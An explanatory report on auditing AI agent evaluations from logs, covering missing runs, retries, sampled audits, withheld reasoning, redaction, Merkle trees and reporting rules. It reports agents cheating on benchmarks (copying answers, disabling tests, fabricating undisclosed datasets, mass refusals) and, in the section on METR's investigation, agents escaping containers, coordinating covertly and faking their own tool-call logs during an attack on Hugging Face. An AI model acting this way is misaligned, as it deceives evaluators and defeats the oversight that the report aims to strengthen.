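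Removing a task matters less for a ranking if the reason applies to every agent. Liu and colleagues dropped three tasks from Accelerate Bench because their graders gave every program a score of zero. This can't have favoured any agent, since none could have scored above zero on them.

The reviewer can look for signs of uneven losses in the 500-task example by checking which tasks the 30 missing runs belong to. If other agents usually fail those tasks, the 63.8% is probably too high. If all the missing runs come from one machine that broke down during a random selection of tasks, the figure is probably close to correct. To make this check possible, the register should record the machine and start time of each run.

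### Retries that raise a score

Repeating runs can raise a score even when the final table has no gaps. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing any given task on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A developer who makes three attempts at every task and reports a pass if any of them succeeds will get a score of about 87.5%.

There would be no increase if the agent always passed half of the tasks and always failed the other half, because the score would stay at 50% regardless of the number of attempts. Real agents usually fall somewhere in between.

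Reporting the best of three attempts is legitimate if the developer labels it clearly. *InfraBench* publishes both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. The second figure is misleading when a reader mistakes it for the first.

A developer can also inflate a score by defining infrastructure errors too broadly. Suppose the agent with the 50% pass rate fails 250 of 500 tasks, and the developer decides after seeing the results that the sandbox caused 50 of the failures. Rerunning those 50 tasks would produce about 25 more passes and raise the score from 50% to 55%. Each decision might seem reasonable, but the developer never checked the 250 passes for sandbox errors.

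Several benchmarks limit when a run can be repeated. Chauhan allows a repeat after an infrastructure failure only if the agent had not completed an answer, and never because an answer was wrong. In Accelerate Bench, running out of time or memory counts as the agent's failure. The replacement for an interrupted run is fixed in advance, and its result counts whatever it is.

*DRAFT-Bench* excluded three of Claude's runs because of software faults and a subscription limit. After seeing the results, its researchers decided to use the first repeat of each excluded run. One of these repeats failed, and they kept that result even though a later attempt at the same task succeeded. A rule written after the results are known deserves some suspicion, but it is more credible if it keeps a failure when a success is available than if it does the opposite.

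Even a fair rule for resuming interrupted runs can give an agent extra time. In the first version of Accelerate Bench, an interrupted agent could continue its earlier session with a new eight-hour limit. In one set of 91 such continuations, 10 agents had more than eight hours in total.

To check retries, the reviewer needs a record of every attempt, including the ones that didn't count. Some tools make it easy to lose some of these records. LangChain documents a way to run an evaluation without logging the runs that end in errors, then repeat only the failed examples and add the new runs to the same experiment. This is convenient when a provider limits the number of requests, but the finished experiment won't contain the failed attempts. A register with a separate row for each attempt would at least show that they happened.

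### Auditing a random sample

A program can match identifiers for all 500 runs, but some checks need a person or a lot of computing time. For example, a reviewer might open each patch, regrade it and compare the log with a ledger. A reviewer with limited time can do this for a random sample of runs.

Suppose the reviewer checks 60 records and finds all of them complete. If 5% of all the records were incomplete, the chance of drawing 60 complete ones would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The 95% upper bound on the incomplete share p is the solution to (1 − p)^60 = 0.05, which is about 4.9%.

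This formula assumes a very large collection of records. For a sample of 60 from 470, the bound is slightly lower, at 21 incomplete records or 4.5%. That is reassuring, but 21 incomplete records could still affect a close comparison. To lower the bound to 1% in a large collection, the reviewer would need to check about 300 records and find no faults.

The reviewer should draw the sample from the register, not from the files the developer supplied, because the 30 missing runs can't turn up in a sample of the 470 logs. A random sample of 60 from all 500 registered runs has a 98% chance of including at least one missing run. The reviewer should choose the sample only after receiving the files or their hashes, so the developer can't repair the selected records first.

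The 4.9% covers only defects that the check can detect. If the harness never saved the replies it rejected, as happened with SWE-agent in the tests described earlier, the reviewer could read 60 such logs and find nothing wrong. The true share of incomplete logs could then be far above 4.9%.

A check of every run can still miss errors that it shares with the original grading. *AGIBenchmark* used a second program to grade all 1,080 runs from the written task descriptions. The two programs always agreed on whether the agent had reached its goal. They disagreed 11 times on whether the agent's report had enough evidence behind it, and the paper reports three cases where the original grader had been too lenient. But the AI coding assistant that wrote the second grader had also helped to build the first, and both graders used the same task data. The paper acknowledges that a mistake in the task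 descriptions could have led both to the same wrong result.

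## What missing trace data does to a result

A gap in the records matters most when it would change a reviewer's conclusion. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited the same research projects with and without their trace logs and code to test how much the conclusion changes.

The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems whose agents plan experiments, write and run the code, and then write a paper about the results. The audit looked for four faults:

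- inappropriate benchmark selection, which means testing a method on easy datasets that flatter it
- data leakage, which means letting the test data influence training
- metric misuse, which means reporting the measures that look best instead of those that fit the goal
- post-hoc selection bias, which means trying several methods on the test data and reporting only the winner.

### Auditing a paper with and without its logs

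For each fault, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The auditor, a language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to decide whether each project had the fault. In one condition it received the task description, the finished paper and some rules for spotting the fault. In the other it also received the project's logs and code.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, paper alone | Faults found, with logs and code | False alarms, paper alone | False alarms, with logs and code |
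|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 52% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 25% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47% | 78% | 44% | 30% |

The F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

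When the auditor read only the paper, it did about as well as a coin toss, flagging 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones. Suppose half of the papers a journal receives have one of these faults. A paper the auditor cleared would still have a 49% chance of a fault if the auditor had read only the paper, but a 24% chance if it had also read the logs and code.

Even with the logs and code, the auditor was not reliable. If only 10 of 100 projects had a fault, an auditor with the overall rates in the table would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90, so a person would have to check every flag. The auditor is an older model, and newer ones may make better use of the logs.

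Part of the difference comes from how the researchers built the test. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them in existing projects. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, no auditor could have found the leak from the paper alone. Real papers can have the same problem, because an agent that leaks data by mistake has no reason to mention it.

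Luo and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement in accuracy for all four faults, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. Calculating the p-values from the percentages in the table gives a result that small only for data leakage. For benchmark selection, the same test gives about 0.002, which is still good evidence of an improvement but much weaker than reported.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, because the auditor always received both or neither. The researchers' explanation is that logs help expose post-hoc selection because they list all the experiments, while the paper may report only one. Code helps expose leakage because it shows how the agent divided the data.

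Some of the undisclosed problems arose without the researchers planting them. In a separate test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data without telling the systems, so a method that used the data properly could score little more than 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.5% in another. In those four runs, it had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this.

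Agent Laboratory also made its own dataset in two of its 20 runs and did not disclose this in either paper. The scores in those papers were 71% and 66%, which looked normal, so a reader would have had no reason to ask about the data. The researchers found one of these cases by reading the code. In the other, the agent's stated reason in the logs was to speed up training or prototyping.

Logs also matter because these systems choose which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 49% of 200 trials, but never picked it when the test scores were left in their original order. A paper about the chosen experiment need not mention the other four, so a reader would need the log to know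 that the system had chosen among them.

### Scores that were too low

Logs can also show that an agent is more capable than its score suggests. When Kirgis and colleagues removed 25 flawed tasks from τ-Bench Airline, as described earlier, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of less than 2% on the flawed tasks.

To find the flaws, the researchers first looked for tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, because a capable agent that follows its instructions will fail if the answer key is wrong. Two language models then read the prompts, logs, submissions and expected answers, without seeing the grades, and judged whether each submission deserved to pass. The researchers checked every task themselves afterwards.

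In nine tasks, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In one task, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price. Without the tool's output and the expected answer, a reviewer would have seen only that the agent failed.

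The method was designed to find flaws that lower scores, so tasks that were too easy to pass could have stayed in the benchmark. The count of 25 is also uncertain, because a team at Amazon checked the same 50 tasks separately and flagged 24, 20 of which were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

UK AISI found another cause of low scores in its own cybersecurity evaluations. Nine anonymised models each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts. In each task, the agent had to find a secret string, called a flag, by breaking into a practice system or analysing a program. The institute noticed that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were unusually long, at around 800 messages each.

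In these transcripts, 95% of the messages from the model B4 were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which rejected it as a wrong answer, and the run continued. B4 called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If the harness had logged tool names but not arguments, B4 would have appeared to be guessing flags at random.

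B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate couldn't show whether it could solve those tasks. UK AISI thinks B4 might have scored much higher if it had not refused, but did not test this.

Other parts of the transcripts revealed more problems. A usage-policy flag appeared in 31% of model B5's transcripts. Three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the harness expected a call every time. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a summary of the study, puts two agents below 50%. Token counts showed that two models had hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the evaluators had set it to "high". The study doesn't establish how much any of these problems lowered the scores.

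### Scores that were too high

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents had passed some tasks in its earlier evaluations by cheating. It built a tool that uses language models to search logs for cheating and ran it on the logs from those evaluations. People confirmed each case of successful cheating in the table. CAISI had collected the logs for other purposes, and the search was possible only because it had kept them.

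| Benchmark | What the agent did | Cases found | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking tasks | Found the answer in an online walkthrough | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | Commands and their output |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code, which included the fix | o3 twice | Commands and their output |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini on five tasks | Submitted patch |
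| CVE-Bench, 15 hacking tasks | Caused the required damage without using the specified vulnerability | Five models | Requests sent to the target |

In one CVE-Bench case, GPT-4o had to send a request crafted to trap a server in an endless loop. It instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a pass.

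The third row shows that a reviewer doesn't always need a log to find cheating. In one task, the bug caused a check in the code to fail, and the patch shows that o4-mini disabled the check instead of fixing the bug. But if an agent copies a correct fix from the internet, the patch may look the same as an honest one, and only the agent's commands would show where the fix came from.

These cases had little effect on the SWE-bench scores. Removing o4-mini's five unearned passes would lower its score by one percentage point. CAISI considers successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but found attempts much more common. On Cybench, every model it examined tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded. Someone who saw only the grades would have taken these attempts for ordinary failures. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

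CAISI also learned from published transcripts that other evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified offline, while CAISI had been running it with internet access so that agents could install software. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify a clear preference. Without those transcripts, someone might have compared scores from the two set-ups, unaware that the agents had worked under different conditions.

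### How much lost evidence can be rebuilt

Reviewers can sometimes recover missing information from what survives. But in *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues point out that if every log entry omits a field and the information left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it.

Repeating the recorded steps can restore some values that a log left out. *TraceCompiler* (2026) did this with logs from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. The logs hide the login tokens that agents use to access the apps. The simulator responds the same way every time, so repeating the agents' calls produced working tokens.

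Of 12,618 calls, excluding documentation lookups, 5,571 (44.2%) succeeded when repeated. *TraceCompiler* attributes the failures to mistakes the agents also made in the original runs, such as calling an app before logging in. But the replay had to choose which token to use for each hidden value, so a successful call doesn't prove that the agent used the same token. The method also depends on a simulator like this one, because a live website may respond differently the next time, and repeating a payment would send the money again.

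A method called implicit execution tracing can recover who wrote what when several agents have contributed to a text and only the text survives. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe how it works:

1. Before the run, each agent receives a secret key.
2. Whenever an agent is about to choose a token, the software slightly changes the probabilities in a pattern that depends on the key.
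3. An auditor who holds all the keys measures how well each token fits each agent's pattern, then averages these scores over a sliding window of text.
4. The auditor attributes each passage to the agent with the highest average, and marks a boundary where the scores indicate a change of agent.

For a window of w tokens starting at position t, the score for agent a is:

f(t, a) = (x_t(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)) / w

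Here x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the pattern of agent a. A single token is weak evidence, but the average over many tokens is much more reliable.

In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, scored 74% to 84%. Language models that inferred the authors from the text alone scored below 33%.

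The researchers also tested whether the method helps to identify the agent responsible for a failure. This is a different task, on a different dataset, so the results aren't comparable with the token figures. They used three procedures for finding the agent at fault:

| Transcript | Right agent named, without tracing | Right agent named, with tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35% to 54% | 33% to 54% |
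| Agents' names removed | 0% to 4% | 22% to 24% |

Tracing recovered roughly half as much without the names as with them. Even with an intact transcript, the best procedure named the right agent only a little more than half the time.

Implicit tracing can't replace a log. It recovers who wrote each passage and the order of the passages in the final text, but not the agents' tool calls or their private messages to each other. *Auditable Agents* concludes that reviewers can't use it to check whether an agent followed a policy or whether somebody altered the records. The developer has to set it up before the run, the agents have to cooperate, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. Nobody has tested it against someone trying to erase or forge the signal, and the published results come from the team that developed it. In the 500 repair tasks, where a single agent wrote every patch,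 the reviewer would learn almost nothing from it.

### Objections to relying on logs

Some evaluators doubt that logs are worth this much effort. One argument is that only outcomes matter, since solving a task by an unexpected route is also a kind of capability, and evaluators can test separately for dangerous behaviour.

A reviewer can check some claims without trace data. If a developer claims only that 300 patches pass the required tests, the reviewer can rerun the tests without knowing how the agent wrote the patches. But people usually read a benchmark score as a prediction of how the agent will do on other work, and an agent that copied a published fix could not do the same for a bug nobody has fixed yet.

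Outcomes can also miss differences that matter to a company choosing between models. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores for passing a task in all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues had a language model search the logs for cases in which the simulated customer persuaded the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting a refund that the policy didn't allow.

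Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* takes a position between these views. The leaderboard now requires logs for every passing run and scores a run zero if the agent exploited a loophole, such as finding the solution online. Requiring logs for passing runs helps catch scores that are too high, but it would not have exposed B4's refusals or most of the flaws in τ-Bench, because the evidence for those was in failed runs.

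Others argue that evaluators should fix their benchmarks instead of reading logs. Buchanan and colleagues used automated checks and a language model judge to find defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed their ranking, so the faulty version would have been nearly as useful to someone who only wanted to know which agent was best.

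Kirgis and colleagues reply that even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut, and that more capable agents will find new ones. Designers can also use logs from earlier runs to find which loopholes to close. Some problems don't come from the benchmark. For example, B4 would still have refused some tasks even if every task had been perfect.

A third argument is that reading logs only moves the error from the grader to the judge. Nobody can read thousands of long logs by hand, so evaluators use language models as judges, and these also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues' data support this concern. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the 50 τ-Bench tasks as flawed, but the researchers agreed on only 23. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, and they agreed on 24. Removing every task that GPT-5 flagged would have thrown out 12 sound ones.

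They reply that a judge can be useful without being perfect, and that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. People can also check a judge's work if it points to the relevant passage, so CAISI's tool gives the message number. The tool also combines the verdicts of several models. CAISI found that its judges were much more reliable when they also received the intended solution.

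Checking the passages a judge flagged corrects its false alarms but not its misses. To estimate how much it misses, people also have to read some of the logs it didn't flag. This is worthwhile because the tests with altered logs showed that models often overlook missing entries. A later reviewer can correct a judge's mistake only if the log still exists.

UK AISI paid about £30 to have a model search 90 long transcripts for one type of statement. At that price, searching all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100, which is modest compared with the cost of many evaluations.

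### Wording a finding when data is missing

When the records can't settle a claim, the reviewer should report it as undecidable and name the missing record. Readers can easily mistake "unsupported" for "false". The table gives invented examples for the 500 repair tasks.

| Situation | Suitable wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| The patch and test output are missing for 12 of the 300 passes | "The records confirm 288 passes. We could not check the other 12 because their patches and test output are missing." | "The agent passed 288 tasks." |
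| Only the harness recorded the runs | "We could not determine whether any run reached the internet, because there is no independent connection log." | "We found no evidence of internet access." |
| Commands lack their arguments in 40 of the 300 passing runs | "We found no copied fixes in 260 passing runs. We could not check the other 40." | "The agent did not copy any fixes." |

The first misleading sentence counts 12 unchecked passes as failures. The second is literally true, but many readers would take it to mean that the agent stayed offline. The third applies a result from 260 runs to all 300, and it doesn't account for what the judge may have missed in those 260.

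The reviewer should report a lost log as a separate finding, as Zhao did with the missing hour of approvals. The finding should state which period and runs the log covered, who was responsible for keeping it, how it was lost (if known), and which claims the loss affects. For example: "The gateway log for 3 March is missing from 14:00 to 17:00. The infrastructure team deleted it by mistake. We therefore could not check the network connections of 22 runs."

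A finding about missing records can be definite even when the claim about the agent is undecidable. For example, a developer who promised to keep the gateway log for a year but deleted it after a week broke that promise, whether or not any run reached the internet. If the losses are concentrated in the runs where a violation was most likely, the reviewer should also report that as a reason to investigate further, but not as proof of a violation.

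Reporting lost logs separately also removes an incentive to keep poor records. Otherwise, a developer whose complete logs show a violation would get a worse report than one who lost the logs that might have shown the same violation.

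## What independent reviewers are given

The developer of the 500 repair tasks could record complete logs and still give reviewers incomplete ones. Somebody may have removed names or passwords, a storage service may have deleted old entries on schedule, or the developer may have chosen which runs to send. The model provider may also have withheld the model's reasoning from the developer.

### Reasoning that the provider withholds

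Many models write out their reasoning before they reply or call a tool, but providers of closed models often don't return this text. In 2025, OpenAI's developer interface returned at most a readable summary. For its newer Claude models, Anthropic's interface returned a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. The harness can send the encrypted text back so the model can continue from it, but neither the developer nor a reviewer can read it. A developer who runs an open-weight model on its own machines can save the full text.

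A log can therefore contain everything the harness received but lack most of what the model wrote, as in the earlier billing example. A summary also leaves things out, so if something is missing from it, a reviewer can't conclude that the model never considered it.

An agent's reasoning matters most for claims about why it acted, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, investigated the attack and had access to the agents' raw reasoning.

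METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a log in which an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". A reviewer who saw only the command and output might have suspected a logging fault. The agent had been testing a way to fake its own tool calls, and it noted in its reasoning that the "spoof" had worked.

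An agent's reasoning is only its own account, and it can be wrong. Many of the agents reasoned that the benchmark's scorer would read their logs to check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI had no such check. The reasoning explains why the agents wanted to fake their logs, but it would have misled anyone who used it to find out how the scoring worked.

For each model reply, the harness should log whether it received full reasoning, a summary, encrypted text or nothing, and how many reasoning tokens the provider reported. A reviewer could then distinguish a model that did no reasoning from one whose reasoning the provider withheld.

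### Redaction and deletion

An agent that handles email or customer accounts can fill its log with other people's personal data. Logs can also contain working passwords, details of unpatched security flaws and trade secrets. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a full log may expose this material, while a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to dispute a decision.

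One recommendation is to give different readers different views, all linked to the same source record. An auditor might see permissions and policy versions, while a person whose booking an agent cancelled might see only the cancellation, the authority claimed for it, and how to get it corrected.

How a developer redacts a log can determine which claims a reviewer can still check. If the developer of the repair tasks replaces every network address with "[address]", the reviewer can't tell whether any connection went to a forbidden destination. Replacing each address with a consistent label, such as "package server" or "outside host 17", would let the reviewer check this, provided that someone independent confirms the labels are accurate.

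Data can also expire before anyone asks for it. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep none. If a review starts two months after the runs, the provider's copies, which could have confirmed the harness's log, may no longer exist. The developer should agree on a retention period with the reviewer before the first run, and count it from the end of the review instead of the date of each entry. Longer storage increases the damage from a breach, so the agreement should also say when to delete the data.

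### Making withheld material visible

A developer who removes something should leave a marker in its place and add it to a list of redactions. The list might look like this for the repair tasks:

| Run | Place | Length | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Entry 48, tool output | 36 characters | Access token |
| 112 | Entry 51, model reasoning | 2,140 tokens | Provider returned only a summary |
| 287 | Entry 9, bug report | 41 characters | Name and email address |
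| 340 | Entries 1–1,904 | Whole log | Storage service deleted it after 30 days |

A reviewer who knows where text is missing and how long it was can judge whether it could affect a claim. A missing access token in run 112 probably doesn't matter for the score, but the loss of run 340's log might. The reviewer still has to trust that the list of missing text is complete and that the developer hasn't changed the withheld text since the run.

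A Merkle tree removes part of that need for trust. It combines the hashes of many entries into one hash, called the root. For a log of eight entries, the harness first hashes each entry to get h1 to h8. It then hashes these values in pairs, so h12 = H(h1, h2), and repeats the process with the results until only the root remains:

root = H(h1234, h5678)

The developer publishes the root and the number of entries when the runs end. Anyone can later check a single entry without seeing the others. To check entry 3, the reviewer needs the entry itself and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678, and does the following:

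1. Hash entry 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
3. Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
4. Combine h1234 with h5678 and compare the result with the published root.

Checking one entry in a log of eight requires three extra hashes because 2³ = 8. Suppose the 500 repair runs produced 2,000 log entries each, or one million in total. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the reviewer would need about 20 hashes to check any one entry, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. With the hash chain described earlier, the reviewer might have to go through the whole log to check the first entry against the final hash.

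The same tree can show that the developer withheld an entry. If the developer hands over seven of the eight entries and only the hash of entry 3, h3, the reviewer can hash the seven, insert h3 and recompute the root. A match means the reviewer has every entry in the tree except entry 3. The developer also can't substitute a milder version of entry 3 later, because the new version would have a different hash.

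Short withheld entries can be guessed from their hashes. If the withheld text is a phone number, somebody could hash every possible number until one matched. The harness can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and the developer withholds that value along with the text. To allow redactions within an entry, the harness has to hash its fields separately from the start.

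The tree can't show that the harness logged every event. For example, a reply that SWE-agent rejected without saving never became an entry, so the root would still be valid and the number of entries would still match.

The hash tree also can't show whether the stated reason for a redaction is true. An entry labeled "access token" could contain evidence of cheating. The developer could let a third party read a random sample of the withheld entries under a confidentiality agreement. The third party could use the hashes to confirm that these are the original entries, then check the stated reasons against them.

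### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had far more material than most outside reviewers, and they described its gaps in detail. The investigators, two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to message each other through Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of this message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files.

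OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for reconstructing the attack, but they couldn't show how agents that used the message board without attacking had behaved. After METR pointed out that the data it had received was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simple search for runs that mentioned the main message board. Some of these were already in the first set.

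The investigators then tested how complete the new set was. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the relevant activity, because most were missing a small part of the run. Some had lost data when containers reset, and others ended early.

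This was a good test because the message board was a separate record of the same events. But with a sample of 100, about 3% of the messages could be missing even if the result were perfect. The test also couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through Artifactory. METR found this plausible but did not investigate it carefully, and it knew that agents had also shared files through outside services.

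The agents had also interfered with the records. Some had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls, so the log showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of faked log entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%.

The fake logs METR found were all small, obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler ones, but argued that agents faking their logs on a large scale would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. An honest developer could still give reviewers a false log, because the harness can write one if the agent gains control of the tools. A second recorder would help only if the agent could not control that too.

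The message board could also have been altered, because agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran it before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR found that agents had tried to delete or edit messages but saw no successful attempt, and considered it unlikely that agents had materially changed the copy.

OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions did not cover the agents' use of message boards in training since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. They also lacked exact times for most actions, so they estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

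OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. A statement at the top of the report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

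Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too long for people to read in full, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided. One of these agents missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. METR saw no sign that its own agents had lied in their analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

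### What "no redactions" means

METR's other assessments show that reviewers can have broad access but publish little of what they saw, or have narrow access and publish everything from the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the use of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a document Anthropic had written about its own models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

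| Review | What the reviewers had | What the developers removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | About 1,300 transcripts, a message board and interviews | Nothing important beyond the redactions noted in the text |
| Four developers | The most capable internal models, with raw reasoning | Nothing important beyond the redactions noted in the text |
| Anthropic's risk report | Only Anthropic's report | Nothing |
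| Anthropic's research | High-level access | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The third review contains no redactions, but its reviewers had no logs to check Anthropic's report against. The fourth is based on much more evidence, most of which readers can't see. A statement about redactions is therefore useful only with a list of what the reviewers received.

METR's approach to risk assessment, published in October 2026, lets it disclose whether a developer used its right to redact and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR also included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help its competitors. METR found that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect,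 so a list of redactions may itself need careful wording.

### Leaderboards that publish logs

Benchmark leaderboards can make logs available to anyone, without a negotiated agreement. Kirgis and colleagues report that SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro (a harder benchmark of coding tasks) and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs alongside scores. Terminal-Bench also requires logs for every passing run, as described earlier. In 2024, SWE-bench began requiring entrants to submit a trace of the steps behind their answers, but let them choose the text format.

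If entrants choose the trace format, their traces may omit tool outputs or rejected replies. A stronger rule would require the run register, the harness's original logs for every attempt, and a list of redactions. The leaderboard could collect a Merkle root of each entrant's logs before releasing the scores, so entrants couldn't edit them afterwards without detection.

Publishing logs can also damage a benchmark, because the logs may contain the answers and developers may train future models on them. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard therefore encrypts its logs before publishing them. Reviewers can decrypt the logs, but programs that collect web pages for training are unlikely to pick up readable answers.

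### What laws and standards require

Most rules about logs concern making, keeping or protecting them. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or in regulated products like medical devices, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

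Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A separate article lets authorities request access to these logs but gives outside researchers no right to see them. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. An agent that only repairs bugs in a benchmark would probably fall into neither category.

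Several standards and drafts add detail:

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1 | A draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight |
| NIST AI 300-1 | A US draft on documenting datasets and models, which leaves whole systems to future work |
| NIST AI 200-2 | A US draft on evaluating AI |
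| IETF draft on agent authorization | Minimum fields for audit records, which must be tamper-evident |

Both documents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were initial public drafts in September 2026. The first matters to a reviewer mainly because it omits an agent's tools and approval steps, which also affect the agent's behaviour.

The IETF draft comes closest to a log reviewer's concerns, but "tamper-evident" means only that a reader can detect changes to existing entries. Zhao found that no field in the guidance would reveal an unrecorded event. Articles 12 and 19 don't require proof of completeness either. Standards such as ISO/IEC 24970 can help a developer decide what to record, but following them doesn't prove that nothing went missing during a run.

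Scientists and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The principles are a scientific consensus, not law, so in practice a reviewer who wants evidence of completeness has to require it in the contract, for example by asking for an independent connection log and a comparison of that log with the agent's own to find entries missing from either.

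### The case for fuller access

Supporters of fuller access argue that reviewers can't find what a developer doesn't think to give them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, so that they can look at internal use and check whether the company's monitoring covers it. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it is preparing to do this work itself.

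After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that outside researchers investigate whether agents had deceived people or worked together, and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR said this would require deep access and could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

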